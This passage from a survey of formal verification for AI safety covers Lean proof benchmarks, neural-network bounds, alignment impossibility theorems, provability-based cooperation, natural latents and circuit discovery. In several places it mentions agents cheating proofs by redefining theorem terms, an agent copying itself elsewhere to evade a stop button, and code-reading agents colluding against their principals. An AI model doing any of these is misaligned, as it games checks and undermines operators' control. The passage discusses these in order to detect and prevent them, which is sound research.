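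Proofs about existing code have also become much easier to get. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) contains 500 theorems from Lean projects on subjects such as compilers and programming languages. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, ran general-purpose models on 100 of these theorems through the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. The models solved between 93 and 100 with no special help. The published scores for two specialised provers are 69 and 94.

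Lwin works for the company that developed the system in the title. He didn't test the other 400 theorems. The results also depended heavily on the coding tool, and one of the models solved only 67 through a third tool. The scores of 93 to 100 fell to between 82 and 89 under a stricter rule that rejects any proof relying on unproved lemmas already in the project.

Lwin's system checks whether an agent has cheated by redefining the terms in a theorem. For example, a theorem might state that some number is the greatest element of a set, using the standard Lean name `IsGreatest`. If the agent redefines `IsGreatest` to mean only that the number belongs to the set, the theorem becomes much easier to prove, but its text stays the same. The system therefore compares what the names refer to as well as the theorem's text.

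Companies have started to build on these results. By late 2026, according to Metz, the companies working on verification with Lean included the start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. Experts can take years to verify a program by hand, and the companies want to cut this to hours or days. They are responding to AI systems that can find and exploit bugs very quickly. Metz adds that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to prove mathematics, because software is messier.

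### Bounds on a neural network

Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded &Truth, helped develop Reluplex, a 2017 tool for proving properties of neural networks. A neural network is also a program, but it has few readable parts and a vast number of possible paths.

Many networks are built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Consider a network with two such units:

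f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x is between −1 and 1.

Suppose the specification is that f(x) never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method calculates the range of each unit separately. Each can return anything from 0 to 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it allows for both units returning 1 at once, which can't happen.

A tool can get the exact answer by splitting the problem into cases:

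- If x ≥ 0, the first unit returns x and the second returns 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, the first unit returns 0 and the second returns −x, so f(x) = −x, which is also at most 1.

The true maximum is therefore 1, and the specification holds. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs.

Checking a neural network against a specification is difficult because there can be so many cases. Each unit is either on or off, so n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer can examine. "Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" proves that finding an input that violates a specification is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every network.

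Modern tools use better bounds to avoid checking most of the cases. On the range from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives 1, so the tool proves the specification without splitting any cases. In larger networks, the bounds are rarely this tight. A tool then splits one unit into its two cases, calculates new bounds for each, and keeps splitting only where the bounds are still too loose.

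Reluplex's developers tested it on an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks had 300 ReLU units each. One property was that the network never outputs "no conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds. For image classifiers, the usual property is that small changes to a given picture's pixels never change its label. Both properties compare a few output numbers over a precisely defined set of inputs.

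*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) describes today's tools as practical for moderate-sized systems and restricted kinds of specification. Large language models are far bigger, as Hatfield-Dodds objected. A tool that could handle one would still need a suitable specification. Nobody knows how to express "the answer contains no dangerous advice" as a comparison of output numbers, because it is a claim about the meaning of a long text.

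### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Agarwal and several other researchers argue that no verification procedure can, even in principle, do what alignment requires. Most of these arguments begin with Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, then by the theorem no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

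Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program ever sends money. For any program P that only performs calculations, we could write a new program that runs P and then sends one dollar. The new program sends money exactly if P finishes, so the algorithm could also decide whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

A safety checker doesn't have to decide every case. For example, a checker that accepts only programs with no payment instruction would be fast and would never accept a program that sends money. It would wrongly reject a harmless program whose payment instruction never runs, but the programmer could delete that instruction and try again. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this checker because it tests the code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) observes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment,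 Static and Dynamic* that algorithms can decide properties of a program's description, such as its length.

Agarwal's claim is broader. It says that no procedure for verifying alignment can have all three of these properties:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Generality:** it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers every possible input.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than some polynomial (a fixed power, roughly) of the size of the system.

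Agarwal argues that any two of them exclude the third:

1. A sound and general procedure would be too slow. The problem is already NP-complete for ReLU networks and simple specifications. For some idealised language models, which can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem means that no such procedure exists.
2. A sound and tractable procedure can't be general. If somebody swaps two units in a network, along with their connections, the network computes the same function with different internals. Agarwal holds that one version may be aligned and the other misaligned, although a sound procedure has to treat them alike.
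3. A general and tractable procedure can't be sound. In a limited time it can test only finitely many inputs, and two networks may agree on all of those and differ elsewhere.

Each of these arguments alone rules out having all three properties. The first rests on established results and supports the conclusion if NP-complete problems have no fast general solution.

The second argument has a serious flaw, because two of the assumptions in Agarwal's main theorem contradict each other. The first is that alignment depends only on the function a system computes, and the second is that two systems can compute the same function and differ in alignment. Agarwal's evidence for the second of these comes from systems that behave alike in training but differently afterwards, and such systems don't compute the same function.

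The third argument applies only to procedures that test a network from outside. A procedure that reads the weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as the two cases for f(x) did.

The conclusion is therefore correct but mostly restates what was already known. How much it matters in practice depends on whether anyone needs a fully general procedure, and a company that wants to deploy one safe system doesn't need a procedure that recognises every safe system. Agarwal accepts this, and writes that guarantees become possible again if the procedure is allowed to reject some safe systems or if the inputs are limited.

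Gumbau Mezquita considers two ways around Rice's theorem. One is that real computers are finite, so in principle someone could check every state. Against this, Gumbau Mezquita cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide which statements are true in all finite structures. Like Rice's theorem, this is a result about every possible system, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that people can verify one fixed finite system, although the check may take far too long.

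The other is to verify a system that rewrites itself one version at a time. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe version will produce a safe successor. This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a self-improving system only once. Its operators could still require each successor to come with a proof of safety, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, but they would have to reject any safe successor for which the system couldn't find one.

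*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that deciding whether an AI system is safe on every input is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for proving that no violation exists. The argument concerns the worst case and assumes a system that can represent any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs. But as Yao mentions, engineers have verified computer hardware for decades, even though its number of possible states also grows explosively. They succeed because they choose designs far from the worst case.

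The papers by Agarwal, Gumbau Mezquita and Yao are unreviewed preprints. Yao wrote that a Lean check of the main theorems was in progress. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) appeared in conference proceedings, but it is a short summary of ongoing work without full proofs.

Young's main concern is specifications. The paper treats a concept such as harm as a random variable O and the AI's specification of it as a variable I, and claims that

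I(O; I) < H(O).

Here H(O) measures the uncertainty about what counts as harm, and I(O; I) measures how much of it the specification removes. The strict inequality means that some uncertainty always remains, but the standard theorem that Young cites proves only "less than or equal to". Though plausible, the strict version needs the further assumption that no specification can fully settle what counts as harm, which advocates of formal specification would dispute.

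Young recommends physical limits on an AI's speed, force and reach. Like a circuit breaker, these would work whatever the software does. Such limits suit formal verification well because they don't require anyone to define harm.

All these theorems are about arbitrary systems, so Omohundro's reply to Dickson, that engineers can choose what they build, applies to them too. The agents in *Vero* did this on a small scale when they replaced difficult algorithms with simpler, less efficient ones. Nobody knows how much ability a general-purpose AI would lose if its developers built it only from parts they could verify, and the loss might be too large for any company to accept.

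### Properties proved of real systems

Several verified systems could help control AI, though nobody designed them for that purpose. *VeriSoftBench* names three of the best known: the compilers CompCert and CakeML, and the operating-system kernel seL4.

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices. The developers of the seL4 kernel proved that its code matches a formal specification, and later that it enforces access controls. A program without permission to change a region of memory can't do so through the kernel. The proof makes no assumptions about the program's intentions, so it applies equally to an AI agent that is trying to escape. It does assume that the hardware works correctly and that somebody has set the permissions properly.

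Programmers usually prove things about source code, but a computer runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. CompCert, a verified compiler, comes with a proof that this translation preserves the program's behaviour, so a proof about a spending limit would still apply after compilation.

For neural networks, the clearest example is the collision-avoidance property. It is a real safety property of a trained network, but that network takes only five input numbers and performs a narrow task. Nothing comparable exists for a large language model's honesty or willingness to accept correction.

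The most realistic addition to this list would be a proof about the software that carries out an AI agent's actions, for example that it passes on no further commands from the agent once an operator presses "stop". This would provide part of what Soares and colleagues wanted from a shutdown button without requiring a theory of the agent's goals. Whoever writes the proof would have to look for the equivalent of the −$500 purchase, such as a copy that the agent had started on another computer before the operator pressed the button.

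A proof about the model itself would be much more useful. It would have to rule out a kind of behaviour people care about, across a large set of inputs they can describe. So far, researchers have produced only much weaker results, such as compact proofs that a very small network reaches a certain accuracy.

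## Conjectures in agent foundations

A verification tool starts with an existing program, but researchers in agent foundations have to invent mathematical objects to represent agents, beliefs and concepts before they can use a prover. They can already answer some of the field's questions with an ordinary program, while others need a difficult proof. Researchers have not agreed on how to state the rest, and Kosoy's hope that provers will speed up the field applies to these only indirectly.

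### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 2.

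Now suppose the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would get 2 points each and no opponent could take advantage of them, but an extra space in one copy's code would make both defect.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a more flexible program, FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove from Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

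When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this rule, but Löb's theorem (1955) determines which one occurs. By this theorem, if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P, where □P is the statement "PA has a proof of P". PA can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway.

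Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Then:

1. PA can establish from the two programs' code that □B → A and □A → B.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get separate proofs of A and of B. PA knows this too, so it proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Putting these together, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
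4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both FairBots therefore find the proofs they search for and cooperate. The argument does not depend on the programs being identical, so two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gives up a point. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which adds a second test. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For this second proof, it may also assume that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

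All these programs are modal agents, which means that their choices depend only on whether certain statements about their opponents' choices are provable. An ordinary algorithm can work out any match between two modal agents without searching for proofs. It computes each choice at level 0, level 1, level 2 and so on, and treats □P as true at a given level if P is true at every lower level. Nothing is below level 0, so every □P is true there. Here are three examples:

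| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot's choice against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| FairBot's choice against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot's choice against CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |

The program's actual choice is the one that eventually stops changing. The algorithm always reaches this choice, because once □P is false at some level, it stays false at every higher level. Each statement of this kind can therefore change only once. If none of them changes from one level to the next, none will change later, so in a match with k such statements the choices are final by level k.

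A neural prover would add nothing here. Two of the researchers wrote a small program that checked the paper's results.

Real programs can't search through proofs of unlimited length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that two FairBots that consider only proofs up to some length k still cooperate if k is large enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that most computer science graduate students wrongly expect these two programs to defect. They also describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. When k is large, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot, because Löb's theorem works equally well for proofs of defection.

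A proof assistant is more useful for these bounded programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) calls the arguments laborious and error-prone to write by hand and presents a Lean version with a separate theorem for each pair of programs. All of it depends on ten definitions, so a reader can check what the theorems mean in about an afternoon.

Theorem provers can already be applied to some of the remaining questions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks how large the search limit k must be for two bounded FairBots to cooperate. The existing theorem proves only that some value is enough. A formula with explicit constants would show whether the required search is practical or would take longer than the age of the universe. Levine suggests starting with two specific programs in a weak logical system and using a computer to find the smallest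 k at which they cooperate.

Even a good answer would need more work before it could serve as a safety measure. Barasz and colleagues call the setting artificial, mainly because it assumes that each program gets a perfectly reliable copy of the other's code. If a player were a large neural network, its opponent would also have to prove what the network will do, which no current tool can do. Cooperation in the model means only that the two programs benefit each other, and Levine adds that agents able to read each other's code could use that ability to collude against the people they work for.

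### Natural latents

An AI might predict the world as well as people do while using quite different concepts. If so, people might be unable to say what they want in terms the AI uses. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. They represent a concept as a latent, a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that isn't observed directly. The temperature of a gas is an example.

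Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Nobody knows the coin's bias (its chance of landing heads), and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Call the two batches X and Y. There are two things to ask of a latent Λ:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, one batch reveals nothing further about the other. The error is I(X;Y|Λ), the average number of bits of information that X still gives about Y.
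- **Redundancy:** either batch is enough to work out Λ. The errors are H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y), the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing one batch.

A latent that satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions, at least approximately, is a deterministic natural latent. A coin's bias mediates perfectly between flips, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. But it fails the redundancy condition, because no finite number of flips reveals its exact value.

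The bias does meet a looser condition, which requires each batch to add little to what the other reveals about Λ. The errors are I(Λ;Y|X) and I(Λ;X|Y), and each is about half a bit for the bias, because doubling the number of flips narrows the estimate by a factor of √2. A latent that satisfies mediation and this looser condition is a stochastic natural latent.

The table compares the bias with three latents computable from the first batch. Wentworth and Lorell computed the 0.06 figure, and the others are approximations from standard formulas.

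| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias (looser redundancy) | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Which side came up more often | 2.9 | 0 + 0.06 | 3.0 |
| Share of heads, rounded to the nearest tenth | 0.9 | 0 + 0.5 | 1.4 |
| A constant, the same whatever happens | 3.9 | 0 + 0 | 3.9 |

The two batches nearly always agree on which side came up more often, but that fact leaves out most of what they have in common. The rounded share is a better compromise.

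Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X and Y. Each has a latent that mediates between X and Y. If Alice's latent is also redundant, meaning it can be read from either X or Y alone, then Bob's latent determines it. This is because Alice's latent is part of what X and Y have in common, all of which has to pass through Bob's latent. With a mediation error of ε₁ and redundancy errors of ε₂, at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent remain once Bob's is known. If Bob's latent is a coin's bias and Alice's is the side that came up more often, that is about 0.12 bits.

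The converse also holds. Bob might use X or Y itself as his latent, since each mediates trivially. So if Alice wants a guarantee that works for any Bob, her latent must be readable from X alone and from Y alone.

### The conjecture and its proof

The theorem needs a deterministic natural latent, but stochastic ones are easier to look for in data. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever there is a good stochastic natural latent, there is a deterministic one almost as good. The version that now has a proof says that there is a single constant C such that, for any X and Y with finitely many values and any latent Λ, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

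I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)]

For the coin, the rounded share has a total error of 1.4 bits and the bias has one of 1.0 bits, so a C of 1.4 would be enough. The conjecture requires a single value of C that works in every case.

In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. Four months later they posted their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and wrote that they expected it to be foundational for nearly all their later work on natural latents. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an error in one step, which nobody could repair. They went on to look for a proof by hand and got partial results. For example, *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* shows that any function of X and Y has redundancy errors of at most H(Y|X) and H(X|Y). These bounds are useful if X and Y nearly determine each other, but for the two batches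 of flips they are about 720 bits each, because one batch gives little information about the order of heads and tails in the other.

Lorell announced a new proof in August 2026, after about a month of experiments in which general-purpose language models wrote statements and proofs in Lean. The constant was 1,771. He said that the argument was too ugly to write out in prose and that he hadn't studied it carefully.

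Another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean, without AI and before seeing Lorell's version. A short piece of linking code turned Lorell's proof into a proof of that statement, and `comparator` accepted the result. This is a very good check against misformalization, because two people would have had to make the same mistake independently. It also takes little work, since the second person writes only the statement.

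Other people then improved the constant, again with general-purpose models. Claude Fable helped bring it down to 698, and a later contribution reached 96. Somebody else posted a Lean repository for a lower bound of 1.948 on C. Lorell's numerical experiments had suggested a true value of about 1.838, which is probably slightly too low.

The models sometimes failed. One researcher spent about two weeks asking Fable for a proof and got an apparent proof with a large constant. He then asked for a Lean version, but gave up after another week, during which the model found and repaired dozens of flaws. Without Lean, he would have had a long, plausible argument and no practical way to check it.

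Lean didn't catch every mistake about what the proofs meant. A contributor used GPT-5.6 to extend the result to more than two observables. He read the formal definitions and was satisfied with them, but later noticed that the proof covered latents recoverable from all the observables but one, when he had wanted latents recoverable from any single observable. A proof of the intended version soon followed. When a commenter asked Claude Opus 5 to review the proof with the constant 698, it confirmed that the code was sound but pointed out that the file's main theorem still used 1,771 and the new constant was in a different theorem.

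Claude Opus 5 also showed that a stronger version of the conjecture is false. In this version, which one participant had wanted, Γ has no more mediation error than Λ, and only the redundancy errors may grow by a constant factor. The counterexample is small enough to check by hand. X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time, so they share 0.531 bits. Λ reveals X with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits and its redundancy errors add up to 0.0047 bits.

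A constant Γ has a mediation error of 0.531, just over the limit. Every other function of X and Y has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, which is 100 times as large as Λ's. If Λ reveals X more rarely, the ratio grows without limit, so no constant factor works. The proved theorem is unaffected because it adds the errors, and the constant Γ's total of 0.5310 is almost the same as Λ's 0.5304.

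A researcher proposed a statement, a machine refuted it, and he started work on a weaker one. Kosoy hopes to speed up this loop. In this case it went quickly because everyone already agreed on the definitions.

### How much the theorem says

Whether the theorem is informative depends heavily on the size of the constant C. A latent that never changes has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the information that X and Y share, so the theorem is informative only if it guarantees a lower total error than that. In the coin example, the unchanging latent has a total error of 3.9 bits and the bias has a total error of 1.0, so the guarantee is trivial for any C above 3.9. With C = 96, the theorem would be informative about two such batches only if they had a stochastic latent with a total error below about 0.04 bits.

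The participants know this, and they want a smaller constant partly because one of them expects a nearly optimal bound to have a proof that explains why the result is true, whereas a proof of a loose bound could explain little. The theorem establishes only that Γ exists, and Lorell would like a proof that shows how to construct it.

Opinions differ about how much the result matters to the wider research programme. In 2025 its authors expected nearly everything to build on it. A year later, one of the people improving it wrote that he didn't consider it particularly important compared with other parts of the work, though it had been a fun challenge. A prover makes it easy to spend months on a problem because it is precisely stated, even if other problems matter more.

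### Questions that a prover can't start on

To choose well, an agent has to consider what would happen if it chose differently. That is awkward if the agent is a program with a known output, because any other output is logically impossible. Researchers call a question about such an impossible case a logical counterfactual. Ordinary logic handles these questions badly, as a short Lean file shows:

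```lean
def choice : Nat := 5      -- the agent takes the $5 note, not the $10 note

theorem ten_pays_nothing (payoff : Nat) (h : choice = 10) :
    payoff = 0 := by
  simp [choice] at h
```

According to the theorem, if the agent takes the $10 note, its payoff is zero. Lean accepts the proof because the agent doesn't take the $10 note, and anything follows from a false assumption. The same proof would work for a payoff of a million. An agent that compared its options with theorems like this could justify any choice.

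People mean something else by "if it took the ten", but they can't use a prover to find out what. Somebody has to propose a definition of "would" for impossible cases, and others have to find it convincing. Barasz and colleagues regard provability as a framework for this kind of reasoning. With it, one can work out exactly how modal agents treat one another, but not which agent is the best one to be.

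"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma: Program Equilibrium via Provability Logic" describes several obstacles to defining the best agent. No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program there is another that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. Restricting attention to modal agents, which choose actions based on what they can prove about their opponents, doesn't help much. If two modal agents ever act differently towards a modal agent, then some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, one modal agent cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, so it rewards cooperation with a program that always defects. Modal agents can also fail against opponents too complicated for them to predict.

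The paper's list of open problems includes finding a definition of optimality that is "natural, nonvacuous, and nontrivial". A prover could help check the last two properties by showing that no agent meets a proposed definition or that every agent does, but it cannot test whether the definition is natural.

The definition of an agent is in a similar state. Levine describes two mathematical traditions. One treats an agent as something that maximises expected utility, while the other treats it as something that predicts its observations and acts to make its preferred predictions come true. The first tradition has strong theorems. In one that Levine explains, Richens and Everitt show that if an agent chooses nearly optimally across a wide range of changes to its environment, its choices reveal an approximate causal model of that environment.

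For example, suppose a doctor program chooses between two treatments. The first can work only if the patient has a hidden condition, and the second only if the patient doesn't. Experimenters set the probability of the condition and watch the program's choices. If it switches from the second treatment to the first when the probability passes 40%, the two treatments must be equally good at that point under the program's model. That gives 0.4 × r₁ = 0.6 × r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the model's cure rates for each treatment when it can work, so r₁ is 1.5 times r₂. Many experiments of this kind recover the whole model.

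The method works only if the experimenters already know the agent's goals, which a safety team is usually trying to find out. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both goals and beliefs from behaviour alone, because many different pairs lead to the same behaviour. Levine's open problem in this area is how many experiments the method needs when the agent's choices are partly random. It is precise enough for a prover, but it still assumes that the goals are known.

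Sometimes a definition turns a vague question, such as what probability to give an unproved statement, into mathematics. Logical induction, one of Hobson's examples of a simple solution, treats these probabilities as prices in a market. Its central requirement is that no trader who can only run fast calculations and risk a limited sum can make unlimited profits. This definition let people prove theorems. Levine presents it as one answer to the question, without claiming it is the only one.

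### Whether real systems fit the theorems

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would be very useful if it applied to people and AI systems, but its assumptions are demanding. It allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but the two agents must agree exactly in their predictions about X and Y. They must also agree on how to divide the world into X and Y, and each must have a latent that explains everything X and Y have in common. If an AI predicts much better than a person, the two would meet the requirement of exact agreement only on topics where both already predict well.

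Natural latents also don't always exist. The temperature of a gas is a good candidate because any sizeable part of the gas reveals it. A speaker's honesty is a much worse candidate because a single conversation may reveal very little about it. The theorem gives no guarantee for the many things people care about but can't infer from ordinary observations.

Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that Bob's latent determines Alice's, and calculating one from the other in a reasonable time may not be possible. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

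Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that the theorem applies to real minds. They expect a system with limited capacity to tend to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything X and Y share. They also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that different neural networks seem to converge on similar internal representations. These facts suggest that minds share concepts, but they don't show that the shared concepts are natural latents. Similar training data might explain them just as well.

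Researchers could test this with two language models trained separately. They would choose several concepts, measure how far each departs from mediation and redundancy in the data, and use the theorem to calculate how much uncertainty about each should remain once the second model's internal state is known. Then they would try to read the concepts from that state. The theorem would help explain the results if concepts with small errors could be read reliably and those with large errors could not. If both kinds were equally easy to read, something other than the theorem would have to explain why. A successful result would not show that the second model actually uses the concept. To test that, researchers would have to change the relevant part of its internal state and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

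## Testing and proving explanations of neural network circuits

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks already make changes of this kind. Their standard method is ablation, in which they replace the output of one part of a network with another value, such as zero, and see how the network's answer changes. A program can use ablation to score a claim about which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

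### Finding a circuit by search

To search for a circuit, researchers first draw the network as a graph. The nodes are parts such as neurons or attention heads (the units a language model uses to move information from one word to another), and the edges are the connections between them. A circuit C is some portion of the full graph G. In a simplified version of the definitions that Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the goal of the search is to

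make |C| as small as possible, subject to ‖f_C(x) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every input x in a chosen set.

Here f_G(x) is the output of the full network, f_C(x) is the output after ablating everything outside C, and |C| is the number of parts in C. The researchers choose δ, the largest error they will accept, and call a circuit faithful if its error is no larger than δ.

A program can try circuits and measure the error of each, but there are too many to try them all. A graph with only 50 edges has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, subgraphs, and testing them at a million per second would take about 36 years. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has about 32,000 edges at the level of detail researchers usually use.

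*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which tests each edge only once. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that ACDC works backwards from the network's output to its input. It ablates each edge and measures how much the output changes, usually by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. ACDC removes the edge permanently if the change is small and restores it otherwise. It recovered most of a circuit that people had already found by hand in a language model.

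This is a greedy search, since it never reconsiders a decision, and it can do badly even on a tiny example. Hadad and colleagues describe a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1
- v₆ = 0

The output is 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂. Suppose ablating a part sets it to 0. A greedy search can remove v₆, but then it stops, because removing any other single part makes the output wrong for some input. It returns five parts, although v₁ alone would give the correct output.

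"Smallest" can therefore mean several things, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four:

| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁ to v₅ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of parts breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

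The weakest kind is very quick to find. The full network passes the test and an empty one fails, so if a program removes the parts in a fixed order, the result must change from pass to fail at some point. Binary search can find such a point in about 15 tests for 32,000 edges. But the resulting circuit may contain thousands of useless parts.

The stronger kinds are much harder to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the search have no efficient method that works on every multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network made of stacked layers. It also proves that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help. Like the hardness results for verification, these results cover the worst case, and a trained network may be easier to search.

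Newer methods are mostly designed to reduce the computation each test requires. EAP-IG, for example, uses gradients to estimate the effects of many ablations at once. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the best intervention-based method and proposes an alternative, CircuitLasso, that infers the connections statistically from the network's activations. Which of the two requires less computation depends on how many places in the network the researchers want to include. Neither is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

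### Testing what the parts compute

A faithful circuit shows which parts of a network are enough to produce a behaviour, but not what those parts compute. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, a way to test hypotheses about what they compute. Suppose a network takes four numbers and outputs the largest, and the hypothesis is that one attention head passes on the largest number and nothing else. While the network runs on the list 3, 17, 8, 5, a researcher replaces the head's output with its output for 17, 2, 9, 11, which has the same maximum. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output 17. The researcher makes many random swaps that should be harmless under the hypothesis and measures how much accuracy the network loses.

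A vague hypothesis passes this test easily. If the hypothesis is only that the head's output depends on the whole list, the researcher may swap outputs only between identical lists, so the accuracy can't fall. A good score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis rules something out.

Statistical tests can show whether a circuit's score is better than chance. A researcher might draw random subgraphs of the same size and count how many score as well. To test minimality, she could remove each edge in turn and compare the drop in score with the drop from removing random edges. These tests still cover only the inputs in the sample.

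### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues use a proof instead of a sample of inputs. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input, and treat the pair as a single network. A verifier that bounds a network's output can then try to prove that their outputs differ by at most δ for every input in a small region around a given image.

They ran the same greedy search twice on each of four image-recognition networks, once with sampled inputs and once with the verifier. The table shows how often the circuits from the sampled search held up throughout the region. The circuits certified by the verifier all held up, by construction.

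| Images | Sampled circuits that held up | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

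Sizes are in neurons for MNIST and in filters (groups of neurons that detect one pattern) for the others. The sampled searches took less than a second and produced slightly smaller circuits, but most of these stopped matching the network after a small change to the image.

A second experiment varied the values of the removed parts instead of the image. Researchers often set these parts to zero or to their average values. Hadad and colleagues tested whether circuits found this way stayed faithful when the removed parts took any values they could have for images in the region. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found with zeros stayed faithful, as did between 33% and 63% of those found with averages. The verifier again produced circuits of similar size that always stayed faithful.

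They also prove when a greedy search is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit. In the six-part example, the search got stuck because adding v₂ to the faithful circuit v₁ makes it unfaithful. The search can't get stuck this way if adding parts to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. This condition holds when both guarantees are checked together, as long as the removed parts can take any mixture of values from different inputs.

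Blocking sets help identify the smallest faithful circuit. A blocking set is a group of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. Any faithful circuit must therefore be at least as large as the smallest selection of parts that includes a member of every known blocking set. In some runs, the greedy search found a faithful circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

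All these networks come from a field that chooses benchmarks that verifiers can handle. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are too limited for state-of-the-art models, so nobody can yet get such a guarantee for a circuit in a large language model.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

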